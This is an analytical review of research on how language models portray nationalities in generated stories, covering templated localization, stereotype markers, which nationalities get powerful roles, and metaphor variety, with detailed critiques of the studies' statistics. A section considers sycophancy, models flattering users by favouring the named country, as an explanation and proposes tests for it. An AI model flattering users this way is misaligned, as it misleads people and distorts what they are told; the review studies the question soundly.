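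When the prompt gave the original tale's title, very few of the results resembled it, and most were inventions in the style of a folktale. Other prompts asked for a Norwegian version of ATU 955, this tale type's number in an international catalogue. The results had roughly the right plot, but many of the details matched the Brothers Grimm's German version, "The Robber Bridegroom". The models nearly always made the suitor's house dark or derelict, as the Grimms did, although it is beautiful in every Norwegian variant. They also tended to write robbers who eat their victims, which is explicit in the Grimms' version but rare or only implied in the Norwegian ones. Refsum found that the tales were Norwegian mostly in their props. DeepSeek, for example, listed cured meat and a barn among the Norwegian features of its tale.

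The catalogue number covers versions from many countries, so it may have steered the models towards the most famous one. The prompts that used the title didn't have this problem, but they mostly failed to produce the tale at all. This suggests the models knew little about it or couldn't recall it from the title.

*Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet and Gemini on three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. The models wrote 54 texts, and Rathore used embeddings to compare them with authentic passages in English translation. On average, the texts were closer to their own tradition than to the other two. Claude's Tamil texts, for example, had a similarity of 0.60 with the Tamil passages and 0.41 with the others. Each model's texts for different traditions also resembled one another, with similarities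 from 0.52 to 0.66. Rathore concludes that the models partly homogenise the traditions.

Neither result is strong evidence about plots. Rathore doesn't give the similarity between the authentic traditions, so it's hard to say whether 0.66 is high. The Rajasthani prompts included names such as Pabuji that also appear in the authentic passages, so the embeddings may reflect those names instead of the plot.

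### How many of the stories have the shared plot?

Rettberg and Wigers don't report how many of the 11,800 stories have the shared plot. They read the stories for four nationalities closely (Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli) and sampled the stories for many others. They found that the same kinds of content kept recurring after the first ten stories for a country. They also ran computer analyses of the whole collection, but these covered words, characters' names and emotions, not plots. The evidence for a shared plot is therefore good for the four nationalities but weaker for nearly all countries.

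The prompt may also have encouraged the similarity. A request for "a Norwegian story" can easily sound like a request for a story about being Norwegian, and a village that recovers its traditions is an obvious way to write one. Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. The 50 stories from the prompt without a country could help answer this. If those stories are also about homecomings and lost traditions, the named nationality can't be the cause. Rettberg and Wigers don't analyse them, but the data are public, so other researchers could.

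The children's stories that Bhatt and colleagues collected, some from the same model, also suggest that what models repeat depends on the kind of story requested, even if they may repeat themselves whatever the request. The phrases the researchers found in stories for nearly every nationality are about a young boy, a school and becoming a role model, and none mentions a return to a home town.

### Removing the words that mark a nationality

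Bhatt and colleagues used a computer to look for templated localization because they had hundreds of thousands of stories, too many to read. They sent each of their 24,125 prompts five times to each of five models, for a total of 120,625 stories per model. Many of the story topics, such as "corruption", came from surveys of values, because holistic localization should be easiest to see where countries' values differ.

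The researchers first removed the words most closely associated with each nationality until a classifier could no longer tell which nationality a story was written for. They then measured how similar the remaining text was across nationalities.

To find the words to remove, they used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often a word occurs in one nationality's stories with how often it would occur there if the word and the nationality were unrelated. For a word w and a nationality c, the formula is

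NPMI(w, c) = log[p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c))] / −log p(w, c)

where p(w) is the share of all the text that consists of the word w, p(c) is the share of all the text that comes from stories for nationality c, and p(w, c) is the share that is both. The result is 0 if the word and the nationality are unrelated, positive if the word is more common than expected, and negative if it is less common. It cannot be higher than 1.

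In a hypothetical set of stories with 10,000 words for each of ten nationalities, Indian stories make up a tenth of the text, so they should contain a tenth of the uses of any word unrelated to nationality.

| Word | Uses in all stories | Uses in Indian stories | Times more common than expected | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| village | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| festival | 300 | 60 | 2 | 0.09 |
| telescope | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.20 |
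| cricket | 100 | 80 | 8 | 0.29 |
| Arjun | 80 | 80 | 10 | 0.32 |

For "cricket", p(w, c) is 80/100,000 = 0.0008, and p(w) × p(c) is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The NPMI is log 8 / −log 0.0008 ≈ 2.08 / 7.13 ≈ 0.29.

"Arjun" and "telescope" are both ten times more common in the Indian stories than expected, but "Arjun" has a higher NPMI because it occurs more often. But NPMI only partly adjusts for rare words. "Telescope", which appears once, perhaps by chance, still ranks above "festival", which is twice as common as expected. Unless the researchers exclude very rare words, some of the top-ranked words will be there by chance.

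Bhatt and colleagues then replaced each nationality's top-ranked words with a mask, a symbol that shows only that a word is missing. They masked from the top 1% up to the top 99% of words, and at each level tested whether the classifier could tell which of the 193 nationalities each story was for. They measured its success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier recognises most of a nationality's stories and rarely assigns other stories to that nationality.

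On GPT-4o mini's unmasked stories, the classifier had an F1 of 0.968, compared with about 0.005 (1 in 193) for random guessing. With the top 11% of words masked, it did no better than guessing. For the other models, this took masking 9% of words for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, 11% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 17% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Masking could confuse the classifier simply by leaving gaps in the text, so the researchers also masked randomly chosen words. The F1 fell more slowly than when they masked the words most associated with the nationality, and it was higher at every level, so the gaps alone don't explain the fall.

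The 9–17% of the vocabulary that Bhatt and colleagues describe as a small subset may not be small in absolute terms. The percentage is a share of distinct words, not of the text's total length. About 1.09% of the Indian markers in GPT-4o mini's stories are known stereotypes, and the paper lists six of these, so there must be at least 6 / 0.0109 ≈ 550 Indian markers.

A list of 550 words can include more than names, foods and places. The six stereotypes include "religious", "mystic" and "undisciplined", which could easily be part of a story's theme. If a model wrote more about religion in its Indian stories, that would be a step towards holistic localization, but the method would mask "religious" as a marker and so remove some of the evidence for it.

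### Would a retrained classifier do better?

Bhatt and colleagues trained the classifier on complete stories and tested it on masked ones. They don't report retraining it on masked stories, which limits what we can conclude from its failure. On complete stories, the classifier can do very well by relying on names such as Arjun, without learning subtler signs such as how often a grandparent gives advice. It may then fail on masked stories even if those subtler signs are still there.

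Masked text also looks very different from the stories in the training data. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that masking often produced texts unlike any in the training data of BERT and RoBERTa, older models of the same general kind as the one Bhatt and colleagues used. In a set of short texts, masking two important words was enough. A classifier's answers for such texts may be unreliable. The test with random words shows that the classifier can handle some gaps, but it doesn't show whether a classifier trained on masked stories could still recognise the nationality.

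The next step is to train a new classifier on masked stories and test it on other masked stories. The same words would have to be masked in every nationality's stories. Otherwise the classifier could learn which words are missing, since "cricket" would never appear in a masked Indian story but might appear in a masked Peruvian one. If the classifier still did no better than guessing, that would be good evidence that only the markers distinguish the stories. An F1 of, say, 0.5 would mean that the stories also differ in other ways.

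### How similar is the rest of the text?

Even if nobody could tell which nationality a masked story was for, the stories' plots could still differ in ways unrelated to nationality. Bhatt and colleagues therefore measured how much text the stories on each topic had in common.

One of their measures is Jaccard similarity, which they applied to sequences of four words. It is the number of different sequences that occur in both stories, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Take these two sentences:

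- Ravi loved to play cricket with his friends.
- Tommy loved to play baseball with his friends.

The two sentences share no four-word sequence, so their similarity is 0. If the boys' names and the sports are masked, the sentences become identical and their similarity rises to 1. Stories that share a real template but have different markers should also show a large increase when the markers are masked.

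The actual increases were much smaller. The table shows the average similarity between stories for different nationalities.

| Model | Original stories | Markers masked | Random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.012 |

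For GPT-4o mini, masking the markers raised the similarity by 28%, but from a very low level. Two 400-word stories would share about 13 four-word sequences before masking and 16 afterwards, out of nearly 400 in each story. The other measure, the longest run of words that two stories share, was also low. It rose from 1.4% to 1.6% of a story's length, or about six words in a 400-word story.

Some increase was likely whatever the plots were. A sequence that occurs in both Indian and Canadian stories rarely contains a word specific to one country, so masking such words removes few matches. Masking can also create new matches, because it replaces different words with the same mask. The increase therefore doesn't show on its own that the stories share a template.

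Bhatt and colleagues point out that masking random words lowered the similarity, but that comparison also has a problem, because each nationality seems to have had its own list of random words. For GPT-4o mini, random masking halved the similarity between nationalities but left the similarity within a nationality almost unchanged (0.022 before and after). Separate lists would explain this, since two Indian stories would lose the same words and still match, while an Indian and a Canadian story would lose different words and match less often. Masking the same random words in every story would be a fairer test.

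Low similarity figures don't mean that the plots are different, since even two stories that GPT-4o mini wrote in response to an identical prompt have an average similarity of only 0.022. It is more informative to compare similarity between nationalities with similarity within them. Before masking, stories for different nationalities were 74% as similar as stories for the same nationality, and after masking they were 83% as similar. Changing the nationality therefore makes only a modest difference to how much wording two stories share, especially after masking. Bhatt and colleagues note that the remaining gap may mean that some signs of nationality survive the masking, in which case the masked stories are not completely indistinguishable.

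### Comparing plots directly

Shared wording is a poor measure of plot. Two stories could be identical until the last sentence, where the child returns a lost coin in one and keeps it in the other. They would score high on shared wording despite their opposite endings. Two stories with the same events told in different words could score 0.

The shared phrases that Bhatt and colleagues list are also typical of children's stories. "There lived a young boy named", followed by a mask, occurs in stories for all 193 nationalities, and "became a role model" occurs for 192. "Loved to play" occurs for 58, with a different sport for each country. Human authors might use many of the same phrases in a short children's story about honesty. The researchers acknowledge that the genre may affect how similar the stories are, and they have no human-written stories for comparison.

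*CreativeInstruct* (2026) tries to compare the events themselves. It has a language model turn each story into a graph whose points are characters, places, objects and events, and whose links show who did what and what happened next. The model then estimates how much one graph would have to change to become the other. Changing a name should have little effect on this estimate, and less than changing the ending.

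*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared the plots of stories by people and by language models. The researchers took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers and collected stories from forum members and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each comparison involved choosing which of two stories was closer in plot to a reference story. Two people judged 100 of these comparisons and agreed on 86%. For the full set, GPT-5 extracted each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and a program compared them. This method agreed with the people's judgements 82% of the time.

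When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the reference story, the program chose it 80–90% of the time for most models. When the reference story and one candidate were both written by people, it chose the human candidate only 31% of the time. So the models' plots are much more alike than people's, even when both start from the same prompt.

These prompts came from a forum for general fiction, so the models' repetitiveness isn't limited to children's stories. But the prompts didn't vary the nationality, so the results can't show how much a nationality would change the plot. The same method could test that by having a judge read a Peruvian story about honesty, with names and places masked, and decide whether another Peruvian story or a Norwegian one has the more similar plot. If the judge chose the Peruvian story about half the time, the nationality would have no detectable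 effect on the plot.

### Stereotypes among the markers

Bhatt and colleagues also checked how many of the markers are known stereotypes. They used SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes that language models suggested and people then rated. It covers 156 of the 193 nationalities. In GPT-4o mini's stories, 61 countries had at least one marker that matched a stereotype about them. Australia had the highest share of matching markers, at 1.9%, followed by the United States at 1.3% and India at 1.1%.

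For 42 of the 61 countries, the average rating of the matching words was neutral or inoffensive. For the other 19, most of them in the Global South, particularly Africa and West Asia, it was on the offensive side. Tunisia and Syria had the highest averages, at 3.7 on a scale where 5 is the most offensive.

The paper's summary describes the markers from these 19 countries as offensive on average, but the average includes only the markers that match a stereotype, not the names, foods and places. For Syria, at most about 0.4% of the markers match a stereotype, and the only example in the paper is "violent". A country's average can therefore depend on one or two words. The order of countries also varies by model. Rwanda has the highest average for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, and Yemen has the highest for Gemma 3 12B.

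The matching also ignores context. "Violent" could describe a storm, and the "beggar" in the stories for Bangladesh could be the hero. Still, these words are on the lists because they are unusually common in the stories for those countries. Someone would have to read the sentences to find out whether the words describe the people.

### Metaphors for different cultures

A metaphor is short enough that a reader can see whether a model has changed the idea or only its wording. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." with a metaphor from a particular culture. They used five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom) and five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil), plus a version of the request that named no culture. They collected 20 answers for each combination, or 600 metaphors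 in total. They also told the model to avoid tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes.

In 17 of the 20 answers about death in India, a clay pot breaks and the air inside it merges with the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Most of the answers about death in China used the image of a fallen leaf returning to its roots, which comes from an old Chinese saying. The metaphors for success in India were much more varied and included stepwells, hand-woven textiles and musical training.

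Chang and colleagues conclude that the model often behaves like a translator that puts local expressions on a dominant way of thinking. The metaphors for death don't fit that description well, because the clay pot and the leaf express different ideas, and neither is a Western metaphor with an Indian or Chinese word in it. The model changed the idea to suit the culture but then repeated it almost every time. A single clay pot would be a good answer, but using it in 17 out of 20 answers reduces Indian thought about death to one school of philosophy.

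The researchers also tested whether the unmarked request produced American metaphors. For each concept, they compared how close the unmarked answers were to the American answers and to those of each other country, which gave 20 comparisons. The unmarked answers were significantly closer to the American ones in six comparisons and to another country's in two. The other 12 showed no significant difference.

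Twenty tests would produce about one false positive by chance. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. At least four of the six results that favour the United States pass it, and neither of the two opposite results does. Three of those four are about death, where the Indian and Chinese answers hardly vary. Almost any answer without a clay pot would be far from the Indian ones, so the unmarked answers may be closer to the American ones without being particularly American. That explanation fits Brazil less well, which accounts for two of the four results and has no single dominant image in the examples that Chang and colleagues describe.

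## Which nationalities get the powerful roles?

Two stories can have the same plot but give the powerful role to different nationalities. If a star student helps a struggling classmate, readers may notice which of them is American and which is Mexican. The star student is the dominant character, the one who helps, teaches or decides. The classmate is the subordinated character, who is helped or taught or has to accept the decision.

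In *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2025), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 stories from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. They wrote 50 scenarios: 15 about school subjects ("learning"), 15 about jobs ("labor") and 20 about partners, friends or siblings ("love"). Each scenario has a power-neutral prompt (for example, a story about an American doctor who works an overtime shift) and a power-laden one (an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need). Each model wrote 1,000 stories of 100 words or fewer for each of the 100 prompts.

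Every prompt describes someone as American, and none mentions a race. In the power-laden prompts, the American is always the dominant character, which complicates nearly every result below.

### Maria the struggling student

The prompts don't specify race, so the researchers estimated it from the characters' first names. The longer version of their paper, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases* (2025), describes how they used the self-reported race of 27 million Florida voters to estimate how likely a person with a given name is to belong to each group. A person named John has an 88.0% chance of being White, and a person named Maria has a 72.3% chance of being Latino. A character called Maria therefore counts as 0.723 of a Latino character, and the remaining 0.277 is divided among the other groups.

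In the power-neutral stories, between 71% and 84% of characters are White by this measure, depending on the model and the domain. The researchers divided each group's share of the characters by its share of the US population. The ratio is typically about 1.25 to 1.34 for White characters and ranges from 0.22 to 0.66 for other groups. The lowest ratio is for Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work, who appear about a fifth as often as they would if the characters matched the US population.

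First names can't identify every group. Hardly any name in the stories has more than a 10% likelihood of belonging to an American Indian or Alaska Native person. The models may be leaving these people out, but many Native Americans have names like James, and the method would count a Native American character named James as mostly White.

The differences are much larger in the power-laden stories. The table shows how often some common names occur in the school stories. Each column is based on 75,000 stories.

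| Name | Student in a power-neutral story | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |

About 18% of the struggling students are called Maria, compared with 0.5% of the star students. The few exceptions all come from PaLM 2, which gave the mostly Black name Amari to star students 1,251 times and gave the name Priya to star students more often than to struggling ones. In the stories about work, though, Priya is the subordinated character 490 times and never the dominant one.

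Shieh and colleagues state that the models are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to omit or subordinate minority characters. Their figures for the omission of racial groups, and their overall figures for subordination by race and gender, are much smaller. The omission ratios of 0.66 to 0.22 mean that a group appears 1.5 to 4.5 times less often than expected. Asian men are 7.7 times as common among struggling students as among star students. Asian women are 3.75 times as common in the subordinated role at work as in the dominant one, but at school they are star students more often than struggling ones.

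The very large ratios come from names that strongly suggest one group. In Claude's stories, Juan is a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. Juan is clearly the struggling student far more often, but the exact ratio is unreliable because it depends so heavily on one story. With three star students called Juan, it would have been 460 to 1.

### Who comes from another country?

In these stories, characters named Maria often come from Mexico, and those named Priya from India. Nguyen and colleagues returned to the same 500,000 stories to count characters with a stated nationality. Searching for country words would miscount them, because "Mexican" may describe food and Jordan may be a person's first name. The researchers therefore trained GPT-4.1 Mini to decide whether a country word describes a character and, if so, which character. On 611 hand-labelled stories, a simple search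 was right 59% of the time when it gave the subordinated character a nationality, compared with 98% for the trained model.

Of the 500,000 stories, 26,774 mention a country other than the United States, and 9,710 of those use the country to describe a character. The paper attributes 9,050 of these to power-laden prompts and 210 to power-neutral ones, and doesn't explain the remaining 450. In the power-laden stories, 8,919 references describe the subordinated character and 145 the dominant one. The ratio of the two, 61.5, is the paper's main result.

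Even the 145 dominant characters have a narrow range of roles, and many have authority only over their own group's customs. Italy accounts for 42% of the 145, and no African country appears. All but two of the Italian stories are about someone of Italian descent who teaches a friend or partner to cook Italian food. Similarly, Shieh and colleagues found that in 18 of the 19 stories where a character described as Native American is dominant, that character teaches a traditional hobby, such as making dreamcatchers.

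Mexico is the most common country among the subordinated characters (18.4%), followed by France (12.4%) and India (12.2%). An earlier analysis of the same stories, *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Nationalities Located in the Global South* (Nguyen, Suresh and Shieh, 2025), had a different top five: Mexico, India, China, the United Kingdom and Russia. France is probably missing from that list because the researchers discarded words such as "French" and "Italian" after a small language model labelled them all as names of languages.

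Nguyen, Suresh and Shieh also compared each country's share of the subordinated characters with its share of the world's population. Sixteen countries, led by Mexico, Ireland, Guatemala, Afghanistan and Syria, had more than twice as many of these characters as their populations would predict. Only seven of the 16 are in the Global South, compared with 85% of the 41 countries that appeared but had less than half as many as predicted, including Indonesia, Algeria and Myanmar. The stories therefore rarely include people from most poor countries, even in subordinated roles.

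World population is an odd baseline for stories about Americans. Mexico borders the United States and is its largest source of immigrants, so one would expect more Mexicans than Indonesians, even though Indonesia has more people. As a next step, the researchers propose comparing the characters' origins with those of actual immigrants.

### Each country's usual role

A count of subordinated characters doesn't distinguish a dying patient from a friend who is learning poker, so Nguyen and colleagues looked at which roles each country's characters have. The 50 scenarios have 150 possible roles, of which 50 are power-neutral, 50 dominant and 50 subordinated. For every country with more than 15 characters, the researchers calculated the share of its characters in each role, then used a clustering program to group countries with similar shares.

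They measured the variety of roles in each group by entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different roles, the formula is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is 0 if every character has the same role and 1 if the characters are split evenly between two roles. With four roles whose shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75. The highest value for 150 roles is log₂ 150 ≈ 7.23, when all of them are equally common. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common roles that would give the same variety, which is easier to interpret.

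| Countries | Entropy | Equivalent number of equal roles | Most common role |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | 2.75 | 7 | New employee with an American software developer as mentor (59.3%) |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | 2.90 | 7 | Patient of an American doctor (57.5%) |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | 2.97 | 8 | Patient of an American nurse (50.5%) |
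| Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Cuba, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | 4.27 | 19 | Friend who learns a life skill from an American (19.5%) |
| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | 4.66 | 25 | Struggling student in a foreign language class (17.7%) |

In the group with India, the second most common role is a friend who learns a new hobby, with just 4.2% of the characters. In one typical story, a senior developer called John becomes the "American father" of a shy recruit called Raj. In the earlier analysis, 1,213 of the 5,000 stories from this software prompt (about 24%) mention another nationality, compared with 562 (about 11%) for the prompt about a doctor and a patient in need.

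Many of the patients live in their own countries. In one story, Dr Elizabeth Osborne treats a girl with a failing heart in a makeshift clinic in rural Guatemala, using a scanner she brought from the United States. In another, a nurse called Susan saves a child with shrapnel in his chest in Afghanistan. Nguyen and colleagues describe the ratio of 61.5 as a finding about characters with immigrant identities, but the girl in Guatemala is not an immigrant. The ratio therefore combines stories about immigrants in the United States with stories about Americans who help people in poorer countries.

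The program grouped Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines and Vietnam together without any information about history. The researchers find this striking because, they write, all four experienced major US military occupation in the past 75 years. War is a plausible reason for three of the four, but the Philippines fits less well because American rule there ended in 1946.

A group with high entropy has varied roles, but those roles can still be unflattering. The group with Mexico and China has the highest entropy, yet more than a quarter of its characters are students who struggle in a foreign language or English class. In one of these stories, Juan has just moved from Mexico and is failing Spanish. The group with France and Japan has slightly less variety, but about 77% of its characters appear in the stories about friends, partners and siblings. In the earlier analysis, 95.9% of the stories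 with British characters were in this domain, compared with 52.0% of those with Chinese characters and 7.4% of those with Indian characters.

The entropy figures also depend on how the groups were formed. A program that groups countries by their roles will put countries with the same dominant role together, so that group will have low entropy. Small samples also limit entropy. Iran has only 16 characters, so its entropy could not exceed log₂ 16 = 4 even if each had a different role. Reporting each country's entropy alongside its number of characters would show more clearly whether Kenyans get fewer kinds of roles than Swedes.

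Characters in the same role may also fare differently depending on their nationality. Nguyen, Suresh and Shieh read 15 stories for each of nine countries and noticed that struggling Chinese students often end up near the top of the class, whereas the Mexican student merely passes. With so few stories per country, this is only weak evidence.

### How much of the ratio comes from the word "American"?

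The power-laden prompts specify the dominant character's nationality but not the other character's. Given "an American doctor", a model is unlikely to make the doctor Nigerian, though it could still write about a Nigerian-American. The patient can be of any nationality. Some difference between the roles would therefore appear even if the model had no tendency to subordinate foreigners.

The power-neutral stories suggest how large that difference might be, because their characters are also called American but have no power over anyone.

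| Character | Does the prompt call the character American? | Stories | References to another country | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a power-neutral story | Yes | 250,000 | 210 | 0.08% |
| Dominant | Yes | 250,000 | 145 | 0.06% |
| Subordinated | No | 250,000 | 8,919 | 3.6% |

Characters whom the prompt calls American almost never have a foreign background, whether they are dominant or not. The ratio of 61.5 is the product of two smaller ratios. The number of foreign backgrounds is 210 / 145 ≈ 1.4 times as high for power-neutral characters as for dominant ones, with "American" in both prompts. It is 8,919 / 210 ≈ 42.5 times as high for subordinated characters as for power-neutral ones, but the prompts for subordinated characters also leave out "American", so this ratio mixes the effect of subordination with the effect of dropping that word. If the 450 unexplained stories were all power-neutral,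 the ratios would be about 4.6 and 13.5, and the second would still mix the two effects.

The prompts never leave the dominant character's nationality open, so nobody can tell how much of the 61.5 is due to the role. If unlabelled doctors were foreign as often as unlabelled patients, the role would have no effect. Nguyen, Suresh and Shieh acknowledged in the earlier paper that the prompts prevent any analysis of which nationalities a model would choose for the dominant position, and they called for experiments in which the model chooses both characters' nationalities.

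Four short prompts would go a long way towards an answer:

- An American doctor treats a patient.
- A doctor treats an American patient.
- A doctor treats a patient.
- A patient gets treatment from an American doctor.

If the doctors in the second version were foreign as often as the patients in the first, the word "American" would explain the ratio. If the patients in the third version were foreign much more often than the doctors, the role would affect which character is foreign. The fourth version tests the effect of word order. The dominant character comes first in the original prompts, so that character probably gets the model's default name.

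The same problem affects the results for race, though less severely, because an American can be of any race. The name Maria is rare among star students (364) and among students in power-neutral stories (550), all of whom the prompts call American. It becomes common only when the prompt doesn't call the student American. The models may associate "American" with White characters, or they may make the second character foreign for contrast. A story that has already used Sarah for the star student also needs a second name. But Emily would have worked as well as Maria, so the choice of Maria still shows whom the models cast as struggling.

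The word "American" also does little to weaken the results about clusters. The prompt doesn't label any of the subordinated characters, so it doesn't explain why Indians become new employees, Guatemalans become patients and the French become friends.

### Comparing the stories with the number of immigrants

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the power-neutral stories leave immigrants out. They compare a figure of 1.8% with the 14.3% of US residents who were born abroad. The 1.8% is 210 of the 11,830 power-neutral stories that mention another country for any reason, such as a Thai meal or a trip to Spain. Those 210 stories are 0.08% of all 250,000 power-neutral stories.

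This makes the gap look even wider, but the two numbers measure different things. The census records everyone's birthplace, while a 100-word story about a doctor's night shift usually has no reason to mention it, so a doctor with no stated birthplace isn't necessarily US-born. Some of the 210 characters are probably US-born, such as a cook with "Mexican heritage". A better comparison would use only stories that mention a character's birthplace or family background, and count how many of those backgrounds are foreign.

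### Every country in the dominant role

In their second study, Nguyen and colleagues varied the dominant character's nationality in the 50 power-laden prompts, as in "a software developer from Canada who mentors a new employee". They used 195 countries and had GPT-4.1 Nano answer each version of each prompt 30 times, which produced 292,500 stories, or 1,500 per country.

A country other than the one in the prompt appears in 17,336 of the stories, but it describes a character in only 172, and that character is always the subordinated one. This was almost inevitable, because the prompt had already given the dominant character a nationality, so that character would have counted only if the story gave them a double one, such as "Chinese-Jamaican". The second study repeats the design of the first with 195 different labels, and the researchers decide who is in charge in every version, so it can't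 supply the missing case either.

The nationality named in the prompt affects how often a story has a foreign subordinated character. With "from the United States" in the prompt, 21 of 1,500 stories (1.4%) have one. The Netherlands comes second with 6. The other 194 countries together have 151 such stories out of 291,000 (0.05%), so the rate for the United States is about 27 times as high. Because 21 is a small count, the American rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 2.0%, but even 0.8% is about 15 times the rate for the other countries together.

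This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that models treat the United States differently, because only the country in the prompt changes. The model sometimes makes the person in need a foreigner when the helper is American, but hardly ever when the helper is Kenyan or Peruvian. The true numbers are probably higher for every country, since the method misses a character "from Cairo" if the story doesn't mention Egypt.

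The comparison between the two studies is weaker because it uses the wrong denominator. Foreign subordinated characters were far more common in the first study, and the researchers checked whether the change of model was the reason. They compared 1.4% for American prompts in the second study with 8,919 / 500,000 = 1.8% in the first, and concluded that the change of model explained little of the difference. But half of the 500,000 stories came from power-neutral prompts and had no subordinated character. The correct figure is 8,919 / 250,000 ≈ 3.6%, which is more than twice the rate for GPT-4.1 Nano and well outside its interval.

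So the newer model, or the change in wording from "American" to "from the United States", may have more than halved the number of foreign subordinated characters. The five older models also differed from one another, so their average is a poor baseline for a sixth. According to Nguyen, Suresh and Shieh, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 mentioned nationality most often in power-laden stories, and Llama 2 and Claude 2 least often.

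### Could the model simply be flattering the user?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models have a bias towards the United States in particular. They also considered whether sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear, could explain the first study's results. A sycophantic model might favour whichever country the prompt names, and so make Americans the heroes only because the prompts asked for Americans. If so, a prompt about a doctor from Kenya should produce foreigners in need of Kenyan help about as often as the American prompt produces foreigners in need of American help, but it doesn't.

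The result rules out the simplest version of the flattery explanation, in which every country gets the same treatment. But the prompts give a character's nationality, not the user's, and someone who asks for a story about a doctor from Peru could live anywhere. To test for flattery itself, a researcher would have to state the user's nationality and leave the characters' open, for instance with "I am Kenyan. Write a story about a doctor who treats a patient."

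A story can also flatter a country without including a foreigner in need. One in which a brilliant Kenyan doctor saves a Kenyan child is just as flattering to Kenya as one in which she saves a Norwegian. To tell whether the model portrays Kenyan doctors less favourably, one has to look at how the stories describe them, because the small number of foreign characters outside the American prompts can't show this.

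### Exams in one group of countries, markets in the other

Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared the language of the stories. They divided the 195 countries into members and non-members of the Group of 77, an alliance of developing countries at the United Nations that now has well over 100 members. This only roughly separates poor countries from rich ones, since Singapore and Qatar are members while Ukraine is not. They used TF-IDF scores to find the phrases most typical of each set of countries, excluding names of countries and nationalities, and sorted the top two-word phrases by hand.

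| Kind of phrase | Typical of Group of 77 countries | Typical of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | said softly, shared news, patiently explained | patient kind, offered help, smiled proud |
| Time | new beginnings, packed memories | none |
| Body | eyes sparkling, squeezed hand | none |
| Setting and work | bustling market, sun dipped, mango tree | stars shine, coffee breaks |
| Education | none | star student, final exam, semester end |

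The researchers read these lists as a contrast between primitiveness and a lack of educational and economic progress on one side, and benevolence, intelligence and competence on the other. The education entries support this reading best. Both sets of stories come from the same 50 scenarios, 15 of them about school, so the scenarios can't explain why exams are typical of only one set.

The contrast is hard to see for kindness, since "patiently explained" is typical of the Group of 77 and "patient kind" of the other countries. The mango tree may reflect climate more than any view of progress, since mangoes don't grow in most of Europe. "None" in the table means only that no phrase of that kind ranked near the top. The paper doesn't give the frequencies, so "final exam" may be only slightly more common in one set than in the other.

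In the example stories, the characters seem to differ more in their circumstances than in their abilities. Karim sells insurance in a Kabul market where the idea is new to many people, and he patiently explains it until a shopkeeper trusts him enough to sign. Amira, in Libya, sells her family's olive grove so that a friend can study medicine in Italy. Emma, a top student in Toronto, helps a classmate with English after school. Karim and Amira are as capable and generous as Emma, but only their stories involve hardship or a wish to leave the country.

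Researchers could compare the characters' power directly by recording who solves the problem in each story. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a paper about older characters in generated stories, examines who has the agency to resolve the central conflict. By that measure, Karim and Emma would both count as powerful, and a character from a poor country would count as powerless only if someone else solved the problem.

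## Does the emotional tone differ by nationality?

Early language models wrote far more negatively about some nationalities than about others. More recent models write cheerfully about nearly everyone, so a comparison of tone may miss the differences that remain. For example, Karim in Kabul has a harder life than Emma in Toronto, but both stories are warm in tone.

### How researchers score tone

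The simplest method uses a word list. People rate thousands of words in advance, and a program adds up the ratings of the words it finds in a text. VADER, a list from 2014 designed for social media, rates words from −4 to 4 and has extra rules for words such as "not" and "very". It converts the sum x into a score between −1 and 1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

A sum of 4 gives 4 / √31 ≈ 0.72, and a sum of 20 gives 20 / √415 ≈ 0.98. Because the score levels off as the sum grows, long texts tend to score near −1 or 1. A 500-word story with somewhat more pleasant words than unpleasant ones can score almost as high as one that is joyful throughout.

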